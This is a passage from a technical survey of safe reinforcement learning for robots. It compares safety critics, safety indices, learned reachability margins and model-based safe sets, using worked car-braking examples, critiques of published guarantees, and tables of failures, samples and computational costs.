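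The experiments used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, and policies that could already make it walk. A random disturbance pushed the robot towards failure at the start of each simulated episode. The network had to predict whether the robot would fall or, in one task, whether a flying ball would hit it. Chen and colleagues trained the network in simulation and also tested it on recordings of the real robot, made while they pushed it or threw balls at it. The table gives the warning time as a share of the longest warning possible, and the share of doomed states that the network classed as safe.

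| Task | Warning time, λ = 0.99 | Warning time, discounted recursion | Missed, λ = 0.99 | Missed, discounted recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 100% | 22% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 98% | 22% | 6% | 60% |
| Simulation, balls | 99% | 23% | 6% | 60% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 81% | 62% | 20% | 45% |
| Real robot, balls | 74% | 14% | 31% | 72% |

A network that classified every state as leading inevitably to failure would score perfectly in all of these columns, so the errors in the predicted values matter too. On flat ground in simulation, the mean squared error was 0.09, compared with 1.04 for the discounted recursion. In the ball task it was 0.13, compared with 0.18, a much smaller improvement than the warning times suggest.

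With λ = 0, the method uses one-step targets without the usual discount, and it did about as badly as the discounted recursion. So the gain came from the longer targets and owed little to removing the bias that γ introduces. Training lasted only 2,000 gradient steps, which leaves a one-step method little time to propagate information about a failure to much earlier states. On the real robot, the longest targets were not always best. For balance, λ = 0.5 gave slightly better warnings than λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensor readings make the distant future less predictable for balance, whereas a motion-capture system tracked the balls precisely.

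A bigger problem for exploration is that the method predicts what happens under one given policy, and its longer targets follow the recorded actions. Suppose an exploring car coasts at 2.3 m and hits the wall. The target for 2.3 m is then negative, although the car could still have braked in time. The one-step recursion avoids this mistake because it takes the best next action instead of the recorded one. Chen and colleagues suggest building their targets into standard algorithms that improve a policy, but those algorithms often reuse data from older, more reckless policies, whose unsafe actions would then affect the long targets.

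### One value for reward and safety

A filter with a perfect margin value still leaves the task policy out of the problem. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that a task policy that knows nothing of safety keeps pushing against the boundary, and the filter keeps interrupting it, which makes for jerky motion. They combine reward and safety in one value, from which the agent picks its actions. Leaving out the disturbances they also model, and with γ close to 1, the recursion is roughly

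Q(s, a) = min( r + max Q(s′, a′), K · safety value of a ).

The safety value is a discounted margin as above, but for the policy the agent is actually following. It caps the task value, so an action that leads to high reward and then a crash can't score above its safety value, which is negative.

The scale factor K has to be large. Suppose the car can park quickly, for a return of 6 and a margin of 0.05 m, or slowly, for a return of 2 and a margin of 0.5 m. With K = 1, the returns are capped at 0.05 and 0.5, so the agent prefers the slow option although both are safe. With K = 200, the caps are 10 and 100, which both exceed the returns, so the agent parks quickly. At this K, an unsafe action with a return of 8 and a margin of −0.1 m would score −20.

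Rao and colleagues show that K = (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)m) is always sufficient, where R is the largest reward per step and m is the smallest margin that a safe policy might leave. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and m = 0.05, K is 2,020. They acknowledge that such large values can make training unstable, so in practice K needs tuning by hand.

The two values depend on each other, because the safety value evaluates the policy that the joint value produces. A small change in the joint value can switch the policy to a different action and make the safety value jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value faster than the joint value, so that it can adjust to these changes. For finite tables, they prove under several assumptions that learning converges to the best safe policy if it gets close enough to a safe configuration. They acknowledge that the strict version of this result does not hold when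 a network replaces the table.

They tested the network version on 11 simulated control tasks, with a learned opponent that disturbed the agent. Over 1,500 test episodes per task, the highest average cost was 0.03 per episode. A conventional filter that intervenes only at the boundary also kept the cost at 0.05 or below in nine of the tasks, but the joint policy earned more reward in ten of the eleven. In a hopping task, the joint policy earned 3,267 and the filter earned 1,170. Most of the joint policy's advantage over the filter is therefore in reward. These results were measured after training, so they are little evidence of how often the agent failed while it was learning.

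### What is there to learn about a safety index?

A safety index accounts for future safety through a formula. Data can be used to learn the formula's parameters or how an action changes the index's value.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula for avoiding collisions:

φ = σ + D ⁿ − d ⁿ − k · (rate of change of d).

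D is the smallest permitted distance, and σ, n and k are positive parameters. For a car approaching a wall, the rate of change of d is −v, so the last term is kv. With the constants at zero, n = 1 gives the linear index kv − d, and n = ½ gives kv − √d, the index whose edge can match that of the car's maximal safe set.

A few measurements can greatly narrow the choice of k. Suppose the strength of the brakes is unknown, but the car records one step of full braking from 4 m/s, in which it slows to 3.6 m/s and covers 0.38 m. The linear index changes by −0.4k + 0.38 in that step, so k must exceed 0.95 for braking to lower the index. The car can make this measurement a hundred metres from any wall, but braking must also lower the index at every other speed and on every surface the car will meet. When the equations of motion are known, *sum-of-squares programming*, a kind of optimisation over polynomials,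 can find the parameters for a whole region of states at once. Chen and colleagues point out that the size of that optimisation grows quickly with the number of state variables.

Once the formula for φ is fixed, the controller must identify which actions satisfy φ(s′) ≤ max(φ(s) − η, 0), which requires predicting the next state s′. The implicit safe set algorithm (Zhao et al., 2021) gets this prediction by querying a simulator, without access to its equations.

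With the index φ = 1.1v − d, a car 4 m from the wall at 3.6 m/s has φ = −0.04. The controller can simulate one step of each action it considers. Coasting raises φ to 0.32, which violates the condition, while full braking lowers it to −0.14, which meets it. Braking at 2 m/s² gives 0.09 and braking at 3 m/s² gives −0.025, so the limit lies between them, and further simulations narrow it down to about 2.8 m/s². The controller then applies the allowed action closest to the one the task policy proposed. It tries actions that violate the condition only in the simulator.

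Ma and colleagues describe the algorithm as estimating the boundary of the safe actions from samples, but object that it needs a "digital-twin simulator", which copies the real system. This requires less than equations simple enough for a quadratic program, but the simulator is still a model. For example, if the simulated car has better brakes than the real one, the algorithm will estimate the wrong boundary.

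### The safe set actor-critic

Ma and colleagues replace the simulator with a network. Their method, the *safe set actor-critic*, trains a function of state and action to predict

φ(s′) − max( φ(s) − η, 0 ).

An action meets the condition if this number is zero or less. For the car in the example, a recorded step of coasting has the label 0.32 and a recorded step of full braking has the label −0.14. The agent can compute each label from the distances and speeds before and after the step. The label doesn't include the network's own estimate for the next state, so training needs no discount factor and doesn't pass estimation errors back from step to step.

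The policy then maximises its task value minus a penalty equal to the predicted number times a weight ν(s). A second network gives each state its own weight, and training raises the weight wherever the policy breaks the condition. SQRL instead uses a single weight for all states, so it limits only the average danger. This method adds the prediction and weight networks to soft actor-critic.

Their motivation is that if a method penalises only actions that have already caused a failure, a policy that has become perfectly safe no longer receives any penalty and gradually loses the knowledge that kept it safe. They show that several standard methods still commit violations after training on Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks, even with the permitted cost set to zero. The index φ keeps producing labels after the failures stop, because coasting towards the wall raises it long before a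 crash.

Ma and colleagues report that the converged policy had zero violations in every environment they tried, including a driving test that ran on a real vehicle controller, and performed comparably to a baseline with a model. During training, however, nothing replaces a dangerous action, so the agent carries out whatever the unfinished policy proposes. Although the method learns a safe policy, it would need a filter on top, perhaps one that uses the same network, before it could explore safely on a real car.

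They also assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that some action always meets the condition. The second assumption matters more. The linear index with k = 0.5 violates it, because in some states even full braking raises φ too far. Even if the network predicts this rise perfectly, no action meets the condition, and the weight ν(s) for such a state grows for as long as training visits it.

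Ma and colleagues' method learns a policy and how actions change the safety index. They describe this as learning the index and the policy simultaneously, but σ, n and k come from a design rule and stay fixed. The ever-growing weights could help learn these parameters jointly with the policy, since they mark the states where the policy can't meet the formula's requirement. But this signal depends on how good the policy is. If an untrained policy never brakes harder than 1 m/s², k would seem to have to be 4, which would keep the car 16 m from the wall at 4 m/s. So the parameters should change more slowly than the policy, and training has to reward a small k, or the learner could settle on an index under which the car hardly moves.

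### Learning margins from camera images

A robot that senses through cameras can't get its distance to failure directly from its state, and an image contains far too many numbers for a grid-based method. An early approach was to compress the image first. Ganai and colleagues list a 2021 race-car method that reduces a 192 × 144 camera view and the car's speed to 40 numbers, then learns safety values from them.

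*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses the discounted margin recursion to train a safety critic and a recovery policy for two-armed robots. Both take their input from a vision network that others have already trained for robot manipulation, and whose weights stay fixed. The network turns colour and depth images into a set of vectors that describe the scene, and the robot's joint positions into one vector for each moving part. The filter works as in Recovery RL, except that it rejects actions with a negative score.

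The pretrained network's input covers a single moment, so its output contains no speeds. Tabbara and colleagues add the velocity of each part because safety depends on speed as well as distance. In their tests with a stationary obstacle, the velocities and the other features they added did not reduce collisions. On robots from the training set, the collision rate was 39.8 per cent with the added features and 37.1 per cent without, although the average contact force was lower with them.

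The critic has to learn to estimate distances from images. The simulator computes the training distances from the obstacle's known position and a set of spheres that approximates the robot's body.

Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter with five robots and five tasks, each with an added obstacle that the robot's planner ignored. Without the filter, 64.1 per cent of episodes had a collision. With it, the rate was 39.8 per cent on the robots used in training and 49.8 per cent on a robot the filter had never controlled. The effect varied widely between robots. The collision rate fell from 66.4 to 13.3 per cent for one training robot, but only from 61.2 to 56.9 per cent for another. A third robot had more collisions with the filter than without it when that robot was left out of the training data. On the training robots, the filter also lowered the task completion rate from 32.2 to 23.7 per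 cent.

A filter that still allows two collisions in every five episodes approximates the margin value poorly. One possible reason is the discount factor. Tabbara and colleagues use γ = 0.9 at 25 decisions per second, so the recursion has an average horizon of about ten steps, or 0.4 seconds. By the arithmetic above, such a critic gives positive scores to states from which a collision is unavoidable but not imminent.

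Another way to learn from images is through a *world model*, a network that predicts the next compressed description from the current one and an action. The margin recursion can then run on predicted paths, so collisions with the wall would happen in the model's predictions instead of on the road. Rao and colleagues mention recent methods that use world models and other generative models to approximate the largest safe set from recorded data. They criticize these methods for either computing too slowly while the robot is running or needing an extra training step that weakens the guarantee. Also, if the world model's training data contain no contact with the wall, it has little basis for predicting what contact looks like.

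### Distances compared with crash labels

Suppose a car has braked fully four times and stopped short of a wall each time. From 4 m/s, it began braking 3 m and 2.5 m from the wall and stopped 1 m and 0.5 m away from it. From 2 m/s, it began braking 1.5 m and 1 m from the wall and again stopped 1 m and 0.5 m away.

Crash labels are 0 at every step in these records, so a safety critic can't learn from them that one state is more dangerous than another. The distances show that, at each speed, starting half a metre closer reduces the margin by half a metre, and that the faster car needs 1.5 m more room. A network that continues this trend to d = 1 m predicts a margin of 0.5 m at 2 m/s and −1 m at 4 m/s. Both predictions are correct, and the network can make them without any crash data. However, the negative margin is an extrapolation, and a network could extrapolate differently.

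This is a large advantage for safe exploration, where the aim is to have as few crashes in the data as possible. However, someone must be able to define and measure the distance, whereas a crash label requires only knowing whether something went wrong. Rao and colleagues assume well-defined, continuous margins and admit that these are hard to specify outside structured settings. For the humanoid, Chen and colleagues use the body's height and tilt to measure balance, and their signal for the ball combines a distance with a plain label for contact.

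A car that can steer needs a safety margin based on more than its distance to an obstacle, because on a slippery road a swerve that misses the obstacle may end in a spin. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the gap to the obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to losing stability. It scales the two to a similar size and merges them with a smooth approximation of the worse value. The combined margin is never larger than the worse of the two and is at most ln 2/κ smaller, where κ sets the sharpness of the approximation. With κ = 10, a state with a scaled margin of 0.1 on both measures gets a combined margin of about 0.03.

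The resulting safety value is learned from recordings of real vehicles driven at their limits, so this part of the training causes no new failures. The learned value then serves as the cost when the driving policy trains. In simulation and with a real vehicle on slippery surfaces, the policy reached its goal more often and kept larger margins than the methods it was compared with. The scaling of the two measures is still a choice, and it affects which states count as failures. With κ = 10, a state is safe if the scaling gives it 0.1 on both measures. If a different scaling gives the same state 0.05 on both, its combined margin is about −0.02 and it counts as a failure, even though the car is neither touching the obstacle nor unstable.

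## What does each approach guarantee, and under which assumptions?

A guarantee is a proof about how a safety function performs that, unlike an experiment, also covers untested situations, provided its assumptions are true. Published guarantees differ in which runs they cover, when they apply and what they assume.

A safe set computed from a model guarantees safety in every run in which the disturbances stay within their bound. Murali and colleagues' grid explorer avoids unsafe cells for an entire run with a probability of at least 95 per cent. A limit on the expected failure rate constrains only the average, so a car that crashes in one episode out of ten meets a limit of 10 per cent.

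Many proofs cover only the policy that training eventually converges to. Every proof also assumes something about the world, for example that the brakes can produce a deceleration of 4 m/s². If the assumption is false, the system may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

### SQRL's theorem

Srinivasan and colleagues state a theorem about fine-tuning, when the agent learns the target task. It claims that whatever policy the agent has at that point, masking keeps its discounted probability of failure below the risk threshold:

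E[I(s₀) + γI(s₁) + γ²I(s₂) + …] < ε.

This is a claim about the average. It applies from the first step of fine-tuning but not during pretraining. It rests on four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues make for the analysis and not for their experiments:

- The safety critic's scores are exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- If an action can lead to a failure state in one step, the chance that it does is greater than ε.
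- The pretraining data cover every state and action that occurs during fine-tuning.
- In every non-failure state, some action has a nonzero chance of leading to another non-failure state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the masked policy's discounted probability of failure reached ε. Then at some point the policy would have to take an action that can lead directly to failure. Since the assumptions rule out small risks, that action would fail with probability above ε, so the critic would score it above ε and the mask would have removed it.

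The mistake is to infer that an action whose probability of failure exceeds ε also has a critic score above ε. The critic multiplies a failure one step away by γ, so an action that fails with probability P can score as little as γP. With SQRL's default values, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, the mask is certain to remove an action only if its probability of failure is at least 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143, but the assumption only guarantees a probability above 0.1.

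### A test with two actions

Suppose an agent keeps returning to the same state, where it can take action a or action b. Action b is harmless. Action a causes a failure with probability 0.12 and otherwise returns the agent to the same state. During pretraining, the agent tries both actions, its critic learns their exact scores, and its policy settles on b. All four assumptions hold in this example.

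The critic predicts what happens if the agent takes an action once and then follows the pretrained policy. Action b scores 0 and action a scores 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, so the mask allows both. Suppose a earns more reward in the target task, and the agent learns to take it every time. Its discounted probability of failure V then satisfies

V = 0.7 · (0.12 + 0.88V),

which gives V ≈ 0.219, more than twice the limit in the theorem. Over 30 steps, the length of an episode in SQRL's lava task, the agent fails with probability 1 − 0.88³⁰, or about 98 per cent.

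The score of 0.084 is correct for an agent that takes action a once and b from then on. But the mask uses this score at every step, no matter how often the agent has already taken the risk. An agent that takes the same risk at every step must keep it to about 0.35 per cent per step or less to fail in no more than 10 per cent of 30-step episodes.

The mask still allows a even if the pretrained policy sometimes took it, up to about 9 per cent of the time. Assuming the safest future actions, as Zhang and colleagues' dead-end critic does, wouldn't help either, because the safest future action here is b, and a would get the same score. Their proof assumes deterministic dynamics, which avoids the problem by ruling out an action that fails 12 per cent of the time.

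Setting γ to 1 removes this case, because a then scores 0.12 and the mask rejects it. With γ = 1, every action that might fail at the next step scores above ε, so the agent never fails as long as the mask leaves some action to take. This result is much stronger than the theorem's claim. It follows easily because the assumptions require that every action that can fail immediately does so with probability above 0.1, and that the critic already identifies these actions. A robot with a 3 per cent chance of falling at each step does not meet these assumptions. Learning a critic with γ = 1 is also impractical, because high scores then spread across the whole state space.

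A corollary about the policies that arise during fine-tuning uses a critic that is exact for the current masked policy instead of the pretrained policy. The published algorithm does not update the critic during fine-tuning, so this would be a different method, and it would not converge in the example. When the agent always takes a, the exact score of a is 0.219, so the mask removes it. The agent then has to take b, which lowers the exact score of a to 0.084, so the mask allows a again.

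### When the mask leaves nothing

The assumption that some action leads to another non-failure state covers only the next step, so it does not ensure a way out of danger. For example, when the car is 1 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, full braking takes it to 0.62 m from the wall. That is not a failure, so the assumption holds in this state, but the car will crash in the third step whatever it does. Every action therefore scores 0.7³, or 0.34, and the mask removes them all.

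For a car without randomness, the condition fails two steps later, in the last state before the crash. Requiring it in every state therefore means that there can be no doomed states, and no real car meets that requirement. With randomness, the condition can hold everywhere and still be of little use. Suppose a robot is on an icy slope where every action has a 20 per cent chance of sending it over the edge. All four assumptions can hold, because the robot has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each step. But every action scores about 0.32, so the mask rejects them all, and the robot is certain to fall eventually. Setting γ = 1 does not help, because every action then scores 1.

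The proof requires every state the agent visits to have at least one action that scores below ε and that the policy might take. Srinivasan and colleagues mention this condition at the end of their proof but do not list it among the assumptions. When the condition fails, SQRL takes the lowest-scoring action it sampled, and the theorem does not cover this case.

The other two assumptions conflict with the purpose of fine-tuning, which is to learn something new. A four-legged robot that has practised walking at 0.3 m/s will probably reach unfamiliar combinations of joint angles and speeds when it learns to walk at 0.4 m/s. Srinivasan and colleagues name such unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a subject for further study. They also define the exact scores using the dynamics of the pretraining task, so the theorem did not apply to an experiment in which they raised the friction of the robot's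 feet by 25 per cent for fine-tuning. They report that SQRL still worked in that experiment, which is evidence for the method.

### The conservative critic's bound

Bharadhwaj and colleagues do not try to prove that failures never happen. They assume only that the agent receives a failure label, and they acknowledge that an agent learning from such labels alone has to fail a few times. Their theorem instead limits the expected failure rate F′ of the policy after each update. With high probability,

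F′ ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · A/(1 − γ)².

χ is the permitted failure rate, for example 3 per cent.

ζ is the sampling error. The algorithm knows the old policy's failure rate only from the episodes it has run, so it may underestimate it. If the agent fails in 3 episodes out of 100, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. This error shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

Δ is the amount by which conservative training overestimates the average advantage, which is how much more dangerous the new policy's actions are than the old policy's. Δ lowers the bound because if the inflated estimate is within the limit, the true value is at least Δ below it. Dividing by 1 − γ converts extra danger per step into extra danger over the whole future, a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99.

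The last term is needed because the algorithm estimates advantages in states the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. A is the largest magnitude of the new policy's average advantage in any state. δ limits how far one update may move the policy, as measured by the KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. The factor 1 − γ is squared because small differences in action can add up over about 100 steps to a different set of states, and extra danger in those states can count for about another 100 steps.

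Bharadhwaj and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. This δ permits only small updates. If the car's policy is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², one update can move its centre by about 0.14 m/s². Suppose A is 0.1. The last term is then

√0.02 · 0.99 · 0.1/0.01² ≈ 140.

No probability exceeds 1, so a limit of 140 permits a policy that crashes in every episode.

A value of 0.1 for A is not unreasonably high. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cannot calculate A before the update, and the only upper limit they give is 2, which makes the term 2,800. To reduce the term to 0.01, either A would have to be about 0.000007 or, with A still at 0.1, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. With δ that small, each update could change the car's average braking by only 0.00001 m/s², so going from coasting to full braking would take about 400,000 updates.

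### Can overestimation rescue the bound?

Bharadhwaj and colleagues rely on Δ to cancel the last term. They show that the new failure rate stays below χ if

Δ > 2√(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)ζ,

and they say that a large enough α, the strength of the conservative correction, ensures this. With their settings, Δ would have to be at least 28. They also cap the critic's scores at 1. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, an advantage lies between −1 and 1, so no critic can overestimate it by more than 2.

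The algorithm's safety limit makes the possible overestimate, Δ, even smaller. It caps the estimated average advantage at (1 − γ)(χ − F), where F is the previous failure rate. For χ = 0.03, this cap is at most 0.0003. The true average advantage is at least −A, so Δ is at most A + 0.0003. The overestimate therefore lowers the bound by at most 100A + 0.03, while the last term raises it by 1,400A. With A = 0.1, the bound is still about 130.

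Bharadhwaj and colleagues interpret their theorem to mean that the probability of failing is "upper-bounded by a small number" that depends on the permitted rate. The formula supports this only if the policy-change term is small or the overestimate cancels it, and their published settings ensure neither. They acknowledge in an appendix that the algorithm breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is inaccurate, but say the guarantee holds for most of the training. Failure rates did drop during their experiments, but a bound of 130 cannot explain the drop.

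This reading also differs from the formula because the inequality behind the bound applies to discounted totals, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues treat F′ as the undiscounted probability of failing in an episode. With γ = 0.99, a failure at the end of a 500-step episode adds less than 0.007 to the discounted total, rather than 1.

Another theorem limits the total number of failures. If the permitted rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of the update, the total after T steps grows no faster than √(N·T), where N is the number of states times the number of actions. A hundred times as much experience would then raise the limit only tenfold. The limit can still be very loose. For the car's grid of 4,141 states with five levels of braking, it is about 144,000 failures in a million steps, multiplied by an unknown constant. With continuous states, N is infinite, so the theorem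 gives no finite limit. The proof also drops the policy-change term on the grounds that Δ outweighs it, so it has the same problem as the bound for a single update.

### Recovery RL's informal argument

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue, without proving a theorem, that the agent will stay away from dangerous regions if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the critic's score. Lowering the score is not enough, however. If the task policy's action scores 0.5 and the recovery policy's action scores 0.4, the second score is still above every threshold they used. If a crash is already unavoidable, the recovery policy can at best delay it.

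Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that with γ = 1 the exact score is the true probability of a future failure, and that also setting ε = 0 would turn the task into a robust control problem. Their published settings are far from these values.

Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees for Recovery RL to future work. They say that if the dynamics and a safe set robust to disturbances were known, the method would have theoretical properties similar to those Fisac and colleagues proved for their model-based framework. This is plausible, but the guarantee would then come from the safe set, and Recovery RL is intended for problems where no such set is known.

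### The invariance argument

A model-based safe set gives a deterministic guarantee that the agent never fails, provided it starts in the set and the filter allows only actions that keep it there. By definition, the set contains no failure states, and every state in it has an action that keeps the agent in the set. Each allowed action therefore leads to a state that is not a failure and from which the agent can again stay in the set, so the same reasoning applies at every later step.

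This invariance condition resembles SQRL's assumption about non-failure states, but it requires the action to lead back into the set, which rules out states from which failure is unavoidable.

The conditions for barrier functions and safety indices turn this argument into a check that the filter can run at each step. When these conditions hold, a barrier function that is zero or more cannot become negative, and a safety index φ that is zero or less cannot become positive.

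Yang and colleagues define the safe set using the larger of the safety index φ and h, where h is positive in failure states, because φ alone can be negative in a failure state. For example, suppose φ = v − d, where v is a car's speed towards a wall and d is its distance from the wall. If the car has pushed half a metre into a soft wall and is backing out at 1 m/s, φ is −0.5.

Since the filter checks where each action leads, the guarantee does not depend on what the task policy will do later, and the policy can even be untrained. Yang and colleagues call this property endless feasibility. A state has it only if the agent can always find an action that meets the filter's condition, whichever permitted actions it has taken before. Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, typically requires only that some suitable sequence of actions exist. An exploring agent needs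 the stronger property because it may try any action the filter allows.

In the two-action test, a filter that requires every possible outcome to stay in the safe set rejects action a immediately, because it can lead to a failure. The filter would also reject an action with a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If every action carries such a chance, no set meets the condition, and the guarantee is unavailable. SQRL and the conservative critic allow some risk, so they can still operate in such cases, but their proofs do not give a useful limit on the total risk.

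### What the model has to get right

The invariance argument depends on the accuracy of the equations that predict the next state. If a car's brakes are weaker than modeled, it can follow its safety filter at every step and still hit a wall.

The disturbance bound also has to hold at every step. Suppose each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a gust of wind that exceeds it. Over 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds for the car, the probability that the bound always holds is only 37 per cent. The probability of a crash is lower than 63 per cent, because a strong gust does no harm if the car has enough room, but the invariance argument no longer rules out a crash.

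In their survey of reachability methods, Ganai and colleagues assume that the controller can observe the full state, but real sensors have errors. Suppose the car is travelling at 4 m/s but its sensor reads 3.8 m/s. The filter calculates a stopping distance of 1.8 m instead of 2 m. If the car starts braking 1.8 m from the wall, it hits the wall at about 1.25 m/s.

A designer who knows the maximum error can add a margin for it. If the speed reading can be 0.2 m/s too low and the distance reading 0.1 m too high, a car with a speed reading of 4 m/s has to stay 4.2²/8 + 0.1 metres away, or about 2.3 m. This protects the car as long as the errors stay within those limits, but it gives up 0.3 m of usable road. A delay in the readings can require a larger margin, since the car covers 0.4 m in a tenth of a second.

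The set also covers only the failures the designer has defined. A set computed for the wall does not protect a pedestrian who steps out from the side. Learned critics have the same limitation, because they learn from failure labels that someone has to define.

### Learned margins and the invariance argument

An exact margin value gives the same safe set whether it is computed on a grid or learned through training. With a suitable recursion, the values in a finite table converge to the correct ones, but this does not guarantee the agent's safety before they converge.

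Small errors in a neural network can also break the invariance condition. Suppose a network predicts the car's margin correctly except at 4 m/s, where its estimate is 10 cm too high. It assigns a margin of 0 to a car that is 1.9 m from the wall at 4 m/s, so the filter treats this state as safe. After one step of full braking, the car is 1.52 m from the wall at 3.6 m/s and needs 1.62 m to stop. The network correctly gives this new state a margin of −0.1 m, which puts it outside the supposed safe set. The set therefore contains a state from which every action takes the car out of the set.

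Yang and colleagues explain that the sets from learned functions are not necessarily invariant, because networks have finite capacity and are trained imperfectly on limited data. They recommend invariant sets with strict guarantees for systems with known dynamics and few variables, and learned functions for larger or unknown systems, where strong guarantees may not be available.

Learned methods often also give up protection against disturbances. Ganai and colleagues' survey classifies 14 main reachability methods. Six of the seven that use a model allow for an adversarial disturbance, the worst one within a bound, while five of the seven model-free methods consider no disturbance. Even with perfect training, the guarantees of those five would hold only without disturbances such as wind, slopes or other agents that behave unpredictably.

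The table compares the guarantees, with the conditions that SQRL's theorem needs after the corrections above.

| Approach | Runs covered | When it applies | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL (Srinivasan and colleagues) | The average, with later failures discounted | Throughout fine-tuning | Exact critic; full data coverage; same dynamics as in pretraining; every nonzero one-step risk above ε/γ; an action that passes the mask in every state |
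| Conservative critic (Bharadhwaj and colleagues) | The average, with high probability | After every policy update | Overestimation that outweighs the policy-change term, which the published settings do not ensure |
| Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | No proof | No proof | Informal argument only: correct critic and effective recovery policy |
| Learned margin value | Every run, usually without disturbances | Once the values are exact | Correct distances to failure; no remaining network error |
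| Safe set grown from measurements (Murali and colleagues) | At least 95 per cent | Throughout exploration | Safe starting cells; known limit on how fast safety changes between cells; known movement |
| Safe set computed from a model | Every run within the disturbance bound | From the first step | Correct equations and disturbance bound; accurate state measurements; a start inside the set |

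## How many samples, failures and computations does each approach need?

Safety approaches can require four things: interactions, failures, computation and engineering knowledge. Interactions are the steps the agent takes in the world or in a simulator, and failures are the crashes and falls that happen during them. Computation is needed both before the agent starts and at each step. Engineering knowledge is what people supply, such as equations of motion or a controller that already works. More of one can often make up for less of another. For example, a designer who knows how hard a car can brake can find its safe set without any crashes, while a learner without that knowledge may need hundreds.

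### SQRL's pretraining

SQRL's agent practises for a fixed number of steps before it starts its target task. Srinivasan and colleagues also limit episode length, so dividing the number of practice steps by that limit gives the minimum number of practice episodes.

| Task | Pretraining steps | Longest episode | Fewest pretraining episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation between lava pits | 50,000 | 30 steps | 1,667 |
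| Walking | 500,000 | 500 steps | 1,000 |
| Cube rotation | 1,000,000 | 100 steps | 10,000 |

Fine-tuning takes another 500,000 steps. At the car's rate of ten steps per second, that is almost 14 hours of driving, not counting resets.

If the walking robot's 5 per cent fall rate during fine-tuning is a share of episodes, the robot fell at least 50 times, and the learner without a critic fell at least 150 times. The critic therefore prevented roughly 100 falls or more, but the robot had already practised for at least 1,000 episodes. If it fell in a tenth of those, practice caused as many falls as the critic later prevented. Srinivasan and colleagues plot failure rates for the practice phase but do not give totals.

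Not every fall during SQRL's pretraining can be attributed to training the critic, because the robot was also learning to walk. The same critic can also serve several later tasks, so the pretraining doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

These figures don't include tuning. A designer who tried every combination of four values of γ and four of ε in separate pretraining runs would need 16 runs, or 8 million steps for the walking robot.

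### Recovery RL's recorded failures

Recovery RL pretrains its critic on recorded steps, some of which contain failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues report how many.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
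| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

The last row comes from the physical robot with the delicate arms. Its operators repeatedly guided the arm towards the nearest obstacle, and the resulting data contain 649 steps in collision. To label failures, they also trained a separate network to recognise collisions from the robot's own readings.

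Recovery RL's pretraining data includes failures on purpose. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed pretraining from the block-lifting task (Object Extraction), Recovery RL did much worse. Its performance dropped far less when they kept pretraining but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy afterwards. Most of what the agent learned about danger therefore came from the recorded failures, so Recovery RL largely moved failures into a supervised phase instead of eliminating them.

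This tradeoff can still be worthwhile because an operator can cause failures in a controlled way, for example by making the arm touch an obstacle slowly or putting a foam wall in front of the car. But controlled failures have to resemble the ones the agent must avoid. If a car only hits foam at 0.5 m/s, its data provide no direct evidence about where it has to start braking at 4 m/s.

The recorded data may also be much larger than necessary. In the block-lifting task, Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, and got significantly worse only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller set had the same share of failures, it contained about 18 failures. This is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated task.

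For the block-lifting task, all the methods also received 1,000 steps of successful demonstrations from a hand-tuned controller, so a controller that could lift the block already existed.

### What a grid costs

A model-based safe set requires computation instead of failures. The table shows how fast the memory and time needed on a grid grow with the number of variables, assuming 100 points per variable, 8 bytes per value (double precision) and a computer that updates 100 million points per second.

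| State variables | Grid points | Memory | Time for one sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kB | 0.0001 seconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 0.8 GB | 1 second |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 TB | 2.8 hours |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 80 PB | 3.2 years |

The car's margin settled after ten sweeps. With six variables, ten sweeps would take 28 hours, or longer if the program has to try many combinations of actions and disturbances at each point.

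A coarser grid with 30 points per variable needs only 5.8 GB for six variables. But if one variable is a distance of up to 10 m, neighbouring points are about a third of a metre apart, which is a large gap for a car learning to park close to a wall.

Some systems also split into parts. If six variables separate into two independent groups of three, two grids of a million points each replace one grid of 10¹² points, and memory falls from 8 TB to 16 MB. Ganai and colleagues describe several methods that use such structure or make strong assumptions about the dynamics. They warn that these methods still need access to the model and do not necessarily scale to the systems that learned policies control.

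A neural network does not need a grid. Recovery RL's critic for the tasks without images has two hidden layers of 256 units. With four inputs, it has about 67,000 weights, which take up less than 0.3 MB. Each extra state variable adds few weights, because only the first layer grows.

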